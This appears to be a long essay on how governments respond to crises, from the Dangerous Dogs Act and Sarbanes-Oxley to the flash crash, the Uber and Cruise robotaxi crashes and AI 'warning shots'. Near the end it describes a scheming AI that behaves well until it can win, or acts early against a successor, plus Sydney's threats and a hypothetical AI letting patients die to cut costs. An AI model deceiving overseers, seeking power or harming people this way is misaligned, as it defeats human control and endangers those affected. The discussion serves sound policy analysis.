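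A researcher could test for a cascade by comparing when concern rose with when new evidence appeared. If concern jumps after television coverage and stays high after reassuring studies, repetition is probably driving it. Anonymous surveys could show whether people privately believed what they said in public. But a real danger can also become well known through repetition, so the researcher would still have to measure the risk itself.

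### The dog law that nobody can show to work

According to *Dangerous dogs* (Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson, 2016), the British government introduced a bill in early 1991, after several dogs had badly injured young children and within four days of the latest attack. The resulting act banned the breeding and sale of pit bull terriers and Japanese tosas. Owners who said their dog was not of a banned type had to prove it. The act also made it a crime to let any dog get dangerously out of control, though this offence applied mostly in public places. The political scientist Christopher Hood described the act as "a synonym for any unthinking reflex legislative response to media hype".

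Hood and his colleague Martin Lodge compared Britain with other countries and found that the Netherlands, Denmark and Ireland had also restricted types of dog after highly visible attacks and strong pressure from the press. That makes it harder to attribute the British law to something peculiar to British politics. A full test of the reflex theory would also need cases where attacks got heavy press coverage and ministers did nothing.

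The law was meant to prevent injuries, but BVA and BSAVA (2023), two British veterinary associations that oppose breed bans, cite a review that found no significant fall in dog bites five years after the act. Part of the problem was enforcement, which Lodge and Hood found was patchy after a short period of vigour (cited in Harding 2022, *Responses to the issue of status dogs*). The act also left a gap unrelated to breed. In 2012 the police chiefs' association told Parliament of ten extremely serious attacks in seven years on private property, where owners were effectively immune from prosecution. Parliament closed most of that gap in 2014.

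The government nevertheless added a fifth type, the XL Bully, to the banned list. The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which reports on how government policy affects animal welfare, found that officials had expected about 10,000 such dogs, but owners had registered more than 50,000. The police expected to spend over £25 million on kennels and vets' bills in one financial year. Nobody has to report a dog bite, so 34 years after the first ban Britain still had no reliable figures on which types bite most.

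### Overreaction by mistake and on purpose

In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, the political scientist Moshe Maor defines overreaction more broadly, as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, whether those costs and benefits are objective or perceived. His earlier article *Policy overreaction* (2012) identifies four kinds, depending on whether the event was good or bad news and whether officials overestimated the information they had or read it accurately. In his scheme, officials can overreact even when they understand the problem correctly.

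Maor thinks that political leaders sometimes overreact deliberately, choosing an excessive policy to please the public or appear well informed. A minister who bans a type of dog to look decisive may achieve that aim even if the ban doesn't reduce the number of children bitten.

Testing Maor's definition requires an estimate of a policy's costs and benefits, a separate survey of what people believe those costs and benefits are, and internal records showing what officials expected at the time. The estimate is the hardest to obtain, because the main benefit of a safety policy is a disaster that does not happen. *Disproportionate policy response*, a review of this research, notes that scholars have written much more about how governments allocate attention than about actual overreactions and their effects on the public.

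### Three security laws in 440 days

Al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days later. Sixty-nine days after the attacks, he signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made airport screening a federal job. He signed the law that combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security 440 days after the attacks.

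Birkland asks whether such changes followed from what the attacks had revealed. He lists failures in intelligence, military planning and immigration control, but not in emergency management, as sound explanations of why the country did not detect or prevent the attacks. New York ran a reasonably well-organised response even though it had to move its emergency operations centre twice under extreme pressure. The response led by the fire department at the Pentagon was also reasonably well organised. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new department, while leaving out the FBI and the CIA, the agencies best placed to prevent another attack. Birkland thinks FEMA was too weak politically to stay independent.

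The aviation law dealt more directly with how the attacks happened, since the hijackers had passed through checkpoints run by the airlines' contractors and then entered the cockpits. But some aviation measures were far better value than others. In 2008, Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year and reduced the risk roughly ten times as much as air marshals, which cost about $900 million a year.

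The Patriot Act's record is also mixed. The government used one of its sections as the legal basis for collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress had given the section an expiry date, so lawmakers had to keep deciding whether to renew it. In 2015 they ended the bulk collection.

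#### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The reorganisation moved preparedness work from FEMA to another part of the department. Officials concentrated on responding to terrorism and paid less attention to measures that reduce damage from natural disasters, such as building codes and keeping houses off floodplains. For some years, part of the federal preparedness money was split equally among the states, whatever their risk. The department also wrote a national response plan under which local officials would follow directions from Washington, although in most disasters local people arrive first and have to improvise.

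That plan was only months old when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Birkland considers the confused response a predictable result of these errors. In 2006, Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA but left the agency inside the department.

The Bush administration's own review argued that a storm of that size would have overwhelmed any authority, and New Orleans had failed to carry out its existing emergency plan. FEMA's decline had also begun before September 11, with the administration's cancellation of Project Impact, a programme that helped communities prepare for natural hazards. So the reorganisation cannot explain everything that went wrong in New Orleans, though it did take staff and attention away from FEMA.

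### Enron, WorldCom and a new regulator for auditors

The energy company Enron hid debts in partnerships it controlled, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other work than for auditing. Reform was moving slowly through Congress when the telephone company WorldCom admitted on 25 June 2002 that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate approved the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 99 to 0, and Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

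The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. The board registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, writes standards for their work, and can fine or ban them. It is a private non-profit body funded mainly by fees on public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget.

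Congress also placed new rules on the companies themselves. Chief executives had to certify the accounts personally, and auditors could no longer sell most consulting services to companies they audited. Section 404, which caused the longest argument, required managers to assess the controls that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts, and required most companies to have an auditor check that assessment.

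#### Romano and Coates

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against the act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress had legislated in a panic, with an election approaching and share prices falling, and had ignored existing research. By her count, 19 of 25 studies did not support the ban on consulting by auditors. Studies also did not show that fully independent audit committees, which the act required, reduced wrongdoing. She wanted Congress to make these rules optional.

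Romano also pointed out that campaigners for better corporate governance had been promoting the rules for years and used the scandals to get them passed.

The costs were much higher than the government had expected. The SEC had predicted that section 404 would cost the average company about $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey of 217 companies, most of them large, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The largest estimate came from accounting researcher Ivy Zhang, who calculated that American companies lost $1.4 trillion in market value around the events that led to the act.

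John Coates of Harvard Law School replied in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007) that the debate had concentrated on the wrong parts of the act. Most people agreed that auditing had been working badly, and Coates considered the PCAOB the most important and promising remedy. He conceded that regulators had applied section 404 too aggressively, but said that its costs had already fallen substantially. In return, he expected less fraud, more reliable accounts and cheaper capital for companies. He did not put a dollar figure on these benefits, and in later work he argued that nobody could do so reliably.

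Zhang's $1.4 trillion estimate is also inconclusive. The act applied to nearly all American public companies at once, so there was no good comparison group, and news of more fraud was also moving share prices that summer. Other researchers used similar methods and found that investors had welcomed the act.

Romano and Coates were partly judging different things. Romano's evidence is strongest against the rules on how companies govern themselves, while Coates makes his strongest case for the audit regulator, the PCAOB. Congress also treated the rules and the regulator differently when, in 2010, it permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check under section 404 but left the PCAOB in place.

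### What governments built after the 2008 crisis

Banks around the world failed or needed rescue in 2008 after losses on American mortgages spread through the financial system. Governments responded mostly through institutions they already had. Central banks and finance ministries lent money, guaranteed bank debts and took stakes in banks. The G20, until then a meeting of finance ministers, became a summit of national leaders. In April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 turned the small Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. The board monitors the world's financial system and coordinates standards, but it cannot force its members to adopt them.

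An existing committee of bank supervisors in Basel wrote stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Chatham House thinks reform went further than after other crises because all the major economies suffered together, understood how the crisis had spread and had capable institutions in place. It also notes that many poorer countries had to follow rules they had little part in writing.

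The main new American body was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed something similar in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Seven federal agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most had other priorities. The Dodd-Frank Act, which passed in July 2010 with only three Republican votes in the Senate, gave the job to the bureau, which opened a year later. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds the bureau, so Congress does not set its budget each year.

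Some lawmakers thought Dodd-Frank had gone too far, and in 2018 Congress freed many medium-sized banks from its stricter supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets and benefited from the change, collapsed within two days in March 2023. Supervisors had been slow to act on problems they knew about, so the old rules might not have saved it. But the Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach had made supervision less effective.

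### Two regulators since 2025

In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC through a budget bill. The proposal was dropped after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill. The SEC's new chairman then pushed out the board's head. In June 2026, the board proposed to withdraw some 2024 quality control standards, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. By August, it was planning to close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

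The PCAOB still inspects auditors and is making long-term plans. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the budget still needs the SEC's approval. The 2027 budget is about an eighth smaller than the board's 2025 budget. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, describes the plan as a return to basics.

The consumer bureau has had a much harder time. The Trump administration told staff to stop most of their work in February 2025 and tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of them. A judge blocked the dismissals that March. In June 2026, an appeals court blocked the administration from immediately cutting about two-thirds of the workforce under a revised plan (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). The bureau and its union then agreed to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent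 director, and a judge approved the agreement (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

The administration also tried to stop the bureau's funding. In September, a third judge found that attempt unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Earlier that month, a Senate committee had voted along party lines to advance the nomination of Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One, to run the bureau, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

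The bureau had passed the ten-year test of durability in 2021 and had survived an earlier hostile administration. Its separate funding protected it from Congress's annual budget decisions but did less to protect it from a director who didn't want the money. The statute that created it helped more. The administration took a day to remove every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which rested on an executive order, but had not managed to close the bureau after more than a year and a half.

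The judges were deciding whether the administration could dismantle the bureau, so none of this shows that the bureau was a bad idea. By its own count, the bureau has won more than $21 billion for consumers, though much of that money moved from companies to their customers and is not a net gain to society. Its opponents say that it duplicates other regulators, makes credit more expensive and escapes normal control by Congress. These are serious arguments, but nobody had to prove them before the administration attempted mass dismissals. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reports that some states have expanded their own enforcement, so at least some officials think the work still needs doing.

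The case against FEMA's reorganisation differs because a specialist in disaster policy could identify work that the change had damaged, and the critics were not just people whom FEMA regulated or a party that had opposed the law. Congress reversed part of the change within four years. The PCAOB is harder to classify, because a smaller budget and fewer rules could reflect either sensible cuts or the influence of the firms it inspects.

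### Speed, breadth and ready-made plans

| Response | Time from the event | Was a proposal ready? | What critics most regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Dogs Act | Bill within 4 days | Little sign of one | Banning dogs by type |
| Patriot Act | 45 days | Largely | Bulk collection of phone records |
| TSA | 69 days | Partly | Costly measures of little value |
| Department of Homeland Security | 440 days | Yes | Moving FEMA |
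| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 35 days after WorldCom's admission | Yes | Section 404 at smaller companies |
| Financial Stability Board | Under 7 months | Yes, an existing forum | Poorer countries' small voice |
| CFPB | 22 months to the law | Yes | Its powers and funding |

The speed of a response is a poor predictor of whether people will later regret it. The dog law was passed very quickly and is widely regretted, but CERT/CC opened within five weeks of the Morris worm and has few critics. Congress took more than a year to create the Department of Homeland Security and still made the mistake about FEMA. Haste probably makes it harder to notice a bad provision, as Romano argued, but extra time helps only if lawmakers use it to check whether each part of the law fits the problem.

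Most of these responses had a ready proposal, so the lack of one does not explain much either. Months before the attacks, a national commission had recommended a homeland security agency built around FEMA. The Justice Department had asked for some of the Patriot Act's powers in the 1990s. A ready plan can even make a response worse if its supporters use an event to pass something designed for another purpose. Officials who had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s could argue for it much more easily after September 11, although Iraq had no part in the attacks.

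In these cases, the charge of overreaction is most closely associated with a reform's breadth, if breadth means reaching people or organisations that had little to do with the event. FEMA had not failed on September 11, many owners of banned dogs had never had a dangerous one, and small companies had not caused the collapse of Enron or WorldCom. The size of the reform matters less. The capital rules after 2008 affected banks in dozens of countries, but those banks had been part of the problem. Seven cases, chosen partly because people argue about them, can only suggest this pattern. It is also easier to see whom a reform should have covered after investigators have agreed on the cause.

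Lawmakers will sometimes draw that boundary badly, so it also matters how easily it can be redrawn. The PCAOB replaced its own standard for section 404 audits in 2007, and an SEC survey later found that the average company's compliance costs had fallen by about a fifth. The Dangerous Dogs Act was easier to tighten than to loosen. A minister could add a type of dog to the banned list by order, but judges could not spare a banned dog that had done nothing wrong until Parliament passed a new act six years later.

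## 2010 to 2026: the flash crash and driverless-car accidents

Trading programs and driverless cars acted without a person approving each step years before AI agents did. When they failed, regulators already had authority over them, though not every response was quick. The SEC approved a rule to pause share trading within five weeks of the 2010 crash, but took fourteen years to get a complete record of trades.

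### How one sale became a crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with markets already falling over fears about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarizes the official investigation, notes that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, when people entered some of the orders by hand and the programs took account of price and time.

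High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds, buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

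By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many dealers' systems had paused automatically, and some dealers withdrew from the market. With almost no real offers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of individual futures trades and concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it. They worsened it by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could, according to the paper. In 2015 American prosecutors added another explanation when they charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the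 next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### A brake in five weeks, a record in fourteen years

The SEC approved new trading rules on 10 June 2010, before there was an agreed explanation for the flash crash. The rules stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five (SEC, 2010). The joint report on the crash came out almost four months later and made no specific recommendations for preventing another one (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

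The halts were easy to adopt because the exchanges had proposed them, the SEC already had the power to approve them, and the five-second stop in Chicago had just shown that a pause could work. They began as a pilot covering only S&P 500 shares, which left room for corrections. A more refined system, the limit up/limit down (LULD) plan, blocks trades too far from a share's recent price and pauses trading if the price stays at the limit. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019. During the trial, on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts under the plan made some investment funds harder to price, and the exchanges later adjusted the rules.

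The SEC proposed its other main response, the Consolidated Audit Trail, even earlier, 20 days after the crash. Staff had almost certainly been working on it already. The database was to record every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options. Regulators had several partial records, but these were hard to combine. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that dozens of specialists had needed four months to reconstruct the events of 6 May (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2012).

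The SEC (2012) adopted the rule on 11 July 2012 but left the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to design and run the database together. These organisations compete, and they had little reason to hurry to build an expensive system that would help the SEC supervise them. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and under the original timetable even the smallest brokers were due to be reporting within three years. But the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 and did not declare the system complete until July 2024.

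The Consolidated Audit Trail also cost much more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget of over $248 million. The increase was partly because planners had expected about 15 trillion records a year, while the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

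Brokers objected to the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail, and others objected to a government-ordered database of Americans' investments. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, calling it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC let the exchanges remove names, addresses and years of birth. In July 2025, an appeals court struck down the funding plan after the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued. The SEC had failed to justify letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

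On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, take over the database and run it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that comments are due by 25 January 2027 and that Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA had supported public funding. The change would remove one of the industry's main reasons to fight the database, but a future Congress could refuse to fund it.

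The database is working, and it is the only one that lets regulators follow orders across all the markets. It also allowed FINRA to retire an older system. But while the halts could interrupt another crash as early as the summer of 2010, regulators didn't have a reliable way to find out what had caused one until the 2020s.

### The death in Tempe

US states decide who may test driverless cars on their roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can order recalls but does not approve cars before companies sell them. California required a testing permit. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without one, and the state cancelled the registrations of 16 vehicles. Uber took its cars to Arizona, which did not require such a permit and whose governor welcomed them.

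On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates road accidents as well as air crashes, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber's design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

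Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. That software would not brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable, even to make the impact less severe. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake in that situation. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

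The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The investigators also asked why Uber had relied so heavily on her attention. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it, and Uber had done little to prevent this. It had gone from two operators per car to one five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog USA, and its Arizona programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

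The criminal case was much narrower. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### Advice without force

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its advice. It made six recommendations after the crash, with mixed results.

- It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, meaning a formal way to find and control risks. Uber had already started, and had also made the Volvo's emergency braking available again. It told the investigators that its new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Uber then left the field, agreeing in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division.
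- It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have experts judge the applications. Arizona passed a law on driverless cars in 2021, but the law relies mainly on companies' own statements that they comply.
- It asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to require applications too.
- It asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March 2020, within the 90 days that the NTSB had requested, but left the assessments voluntary.

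NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes on 29 June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. Its Standing General Order covered both driverless cars and ordinary cars with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them and give more details within ten days.

NHTSA had the legal power to issue the order sooner, because it used its existing authority to demand information about possible defects. The Tempe accident had shown why the information was needed, but the timing probably had more to do with the change of administration in January 2021 and the attention that crashes involving driver assistance were attracting.

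In April 2025, under another new administration, NHTSA loosened the order, saying it wanted to remove unnecessary burdens. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report crashes that cause only minor property damage. A five-day wait makes little difference to a regulator studying trends, but it matters more if the same fault could injure someone else in the meantime.

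### What Cruise left out

California had given Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), permits to carry passengers in San Francisco with no one at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

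The human driver had started the accident, and a careful person driving the Cruise car might also have hit the pedestrian. But a specific error in the Cruise car's software caused it to drag her after it had stopped.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired. But the staff at the meeting did not mention it, intending instead to show it by playing a video. Connection problems may have prevented the officials from seeing all of the video. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

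On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm did not conclude that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive the DMV, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

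The injury alone might have led to restrictions, but the DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the accident and acted once it had the missing information. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to repair the software error, but it was harder to show officials that they would hear about the next one. AI developers have created a similar problem by taking weeks or months to disclose some of their agents' break-ins.

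The federal reporting order made the omission more costly. It required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA, and the company's early reports also left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise's robotaxi business did not recover from the suspension. Two days after it, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. On 10 December 2024, GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the accident was not the only cause. But a year without paying customers had left Cruise far behind Waymo, its main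 rival.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now gives more than half a million rides a week. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no repair, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

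Waymo's overall record looks good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The federal order lets outsiders check many of the crashes, but they depend on Waymo for much of the mileage data.

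The comparison has limits. Human drivers do not report every crash, so researchers have to estimate part of the human rate. Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions, because human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance at the American average of roughly one death per 80 million miles. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets.

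Crash figures would also leave out the behaviour that worried California. If a car drives into a construction zone and hits nobody, that does not count as a crash, even if workers had to jump out of its way. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unsafe around road closures.

### What a permit and an investigator changed

| Response | Time from the event | Who acted | Power used |
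|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in trading of single shares | 35 days | SEC and exchanges | Approval of exchange rules |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | 26 months to the rule, 14 years to completion | SEC, through the exchanges | An order to build a shared system |
| Suspension of Uber's tests in Arizona | 8 days | The governor | State control of roads |
| Federal crash reporting | 39 months | NHTSA | Existing power to demand information |
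| Suspension of Cruise's permits | 22 days | California DMV | Withdrawal of permission |

The quickest responses stopped or paused an activity. Officials could take these steps before they fully understood what had gone wrong, and could reverse them later. Collecting information took much longer, even though it seems less drastic than halting a company's business. The delay in the crash-reporting order is harder to excuse than the delay in the audit trail, because only the audit trail needed new technology and the cooperation of competing exchanges.

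California's permits let officials act quickly, and they also meant that Cruise had to persuade the DMV to trust its cars and its reports, because it could not carry passengers without the DMV's permission. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, but the state had not examined beforehand how Uber planned to supervise its operators. A permit does not guarantee a good examination, since California had approved Cruise's service before Cruise's accident.

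In Tempe, the NTSB's independent investigation explained how Uber's decisions had made one distracted person so dangerous, which the criminal case would not have done. But Arizona could ignore the NTSB's advice. California could enforce its decisions, but it depended at first on Cruise's version of events. The most detailed public account of Cruise's conduct came from lawyers whom the company had chosen and was paying. Their report was unflattering, but Cruise could decide what to publish.

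Licensing can also do harm, as when the FDA delays a useful drug. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, keeping its cars off the road would lead to more injuries. California limited that harm by barring the cars only from freeways. Permits are also harder to enforce when a company can move elsewhere. Uber avoided California's permit by moving its cars to Arizona, and a company running AI agents could move to another jurisdiction without transporting anything.

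## 2022 to mid-2026: the dispute over warning shots and the plans made in advance

Before any AI agent broke into a stranger's computers, the release of ChatGPT had done more than any other event to put AI on governments' agendas. OpenAI launched the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. The launch does not meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because it hurt nobody and happened in no particular place. It does fit Kingdon's looser definition, which included symbols that suddenly catch on. Many people had assumed that computers could not converse as well as ChatGPT did, and officials found out otherwise at the same time as everyone else.

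Thousands of researchers then signed open letters about the dangers of AI. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, which they were already negotiating. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park that ended with a non-binding declaration.

### What became of the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test the most capable models and study their risks, in the week of the summit, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Britain built its institute from a task force that had started work earlier that year, and the US government put its own inside NIST. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The British and American institutes had no statutes of their own and could not stop a release, and they relied on developers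 to give them access to models voluntarily.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute and still tests models. Andrew Strait, its head of societal resilience, spoke at a conference in Dublin in June 2026 (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). He said that cyberattacks used to be expensive, slow and dependent on experts, but the institute's tests showed this changing.

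The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had a harder time. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reports that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Lewis's findings suggest that a statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but CISA's long vacancy shows that it would not guarantee the centre a director.

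### The case for planning around a warning shot

Early writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, mostly expected no warning shot. They thought a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the first clear evidence would come too late to act on.

Some researchers now think a visible failure is more likely. A model with aims of its own might act before it was ready, because developers replace their models every few months and its successor might not share those aims. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt something it could not finish or hide. If progress is gradual, there is more time for small failures to happen.

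The political argument is that governments find it hard to regulate a danger nobody has seen. A warning shot would let advocates ask officials to respond to an actual failure rather than a prediction. Some people in the industry have said their views depend on such evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that much stronger action may eventually be justified, but only with better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write effective rules.

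Chatham House made the fullest version of this case a few months before the first major incidents. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued that better summits would not produce binding international rules, because the United States did not want to constrain its own companies through treaties and China could not accept inspectors examining its models. A crisis might briefly weaken those objections. The paper says that crises often lead to rules, though not reliably good ones, and that people who arrive with a plan are more likely to shape them.

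Some advocates think they would have only about 72 hours before the first explanation of an event became fixed. They worry most that people would blame one bad model or one careless company and see no wider problem. They want to decide beforehand who will brief officials, which experts will speak to journalists and what law to ask for. Much of the basic research was still missing in 2025, when *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda, listed as open questions which events would persuade which decision-makers and how a warning shot could lead to useful changes.

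### Why a near-disaster might teach people nothing

By definition, a warning shot does limited harm, so anyone who doubts the danger can point to how little happened. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. A few people took this as evidence that developers could not control their models. Many others found it funny because the chatbot could not carry out its threats, and Microsoft treated it as a fault to patch. Critics of the idea say that "warning shot" is an interpretation of an event, not something people can observe in it. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power similarly drew opposite lessons from Three Mile Island.

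Repetition makes this worse if people get used to each failure before the next one happens. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found in experiments on climate change that people soon adjust to gradual warming. Participants saw the warming as more urgent when they learned whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of temperatures. By analogy, some researchers suggest that the safety institutes should publish one prominent summary of test results every six months, since a steady series of alarming papers may have less effect.

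The cause of an incident may also be unclear for weeks. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that lets thousands of intensive care patients die because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. News would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspected murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

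The usual reply is that people can prepare for this, because the public is more likely to recognise an example if it already has a rough idea of how AI systems could get out of control. Seismologists had done decades of such work before the San Fernando earthquake. But the reply concedes much of the objection, because it means a warning shot is only as useful as the persuasion that came before it.

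AI companies also hold the best evidence about an incident and have the most to lose by publishing it. By the time one happens, their customers may depend on the system, so a quick repair looks much less disruptive than switching it off.

#### A model in which fear doesn't slow the race

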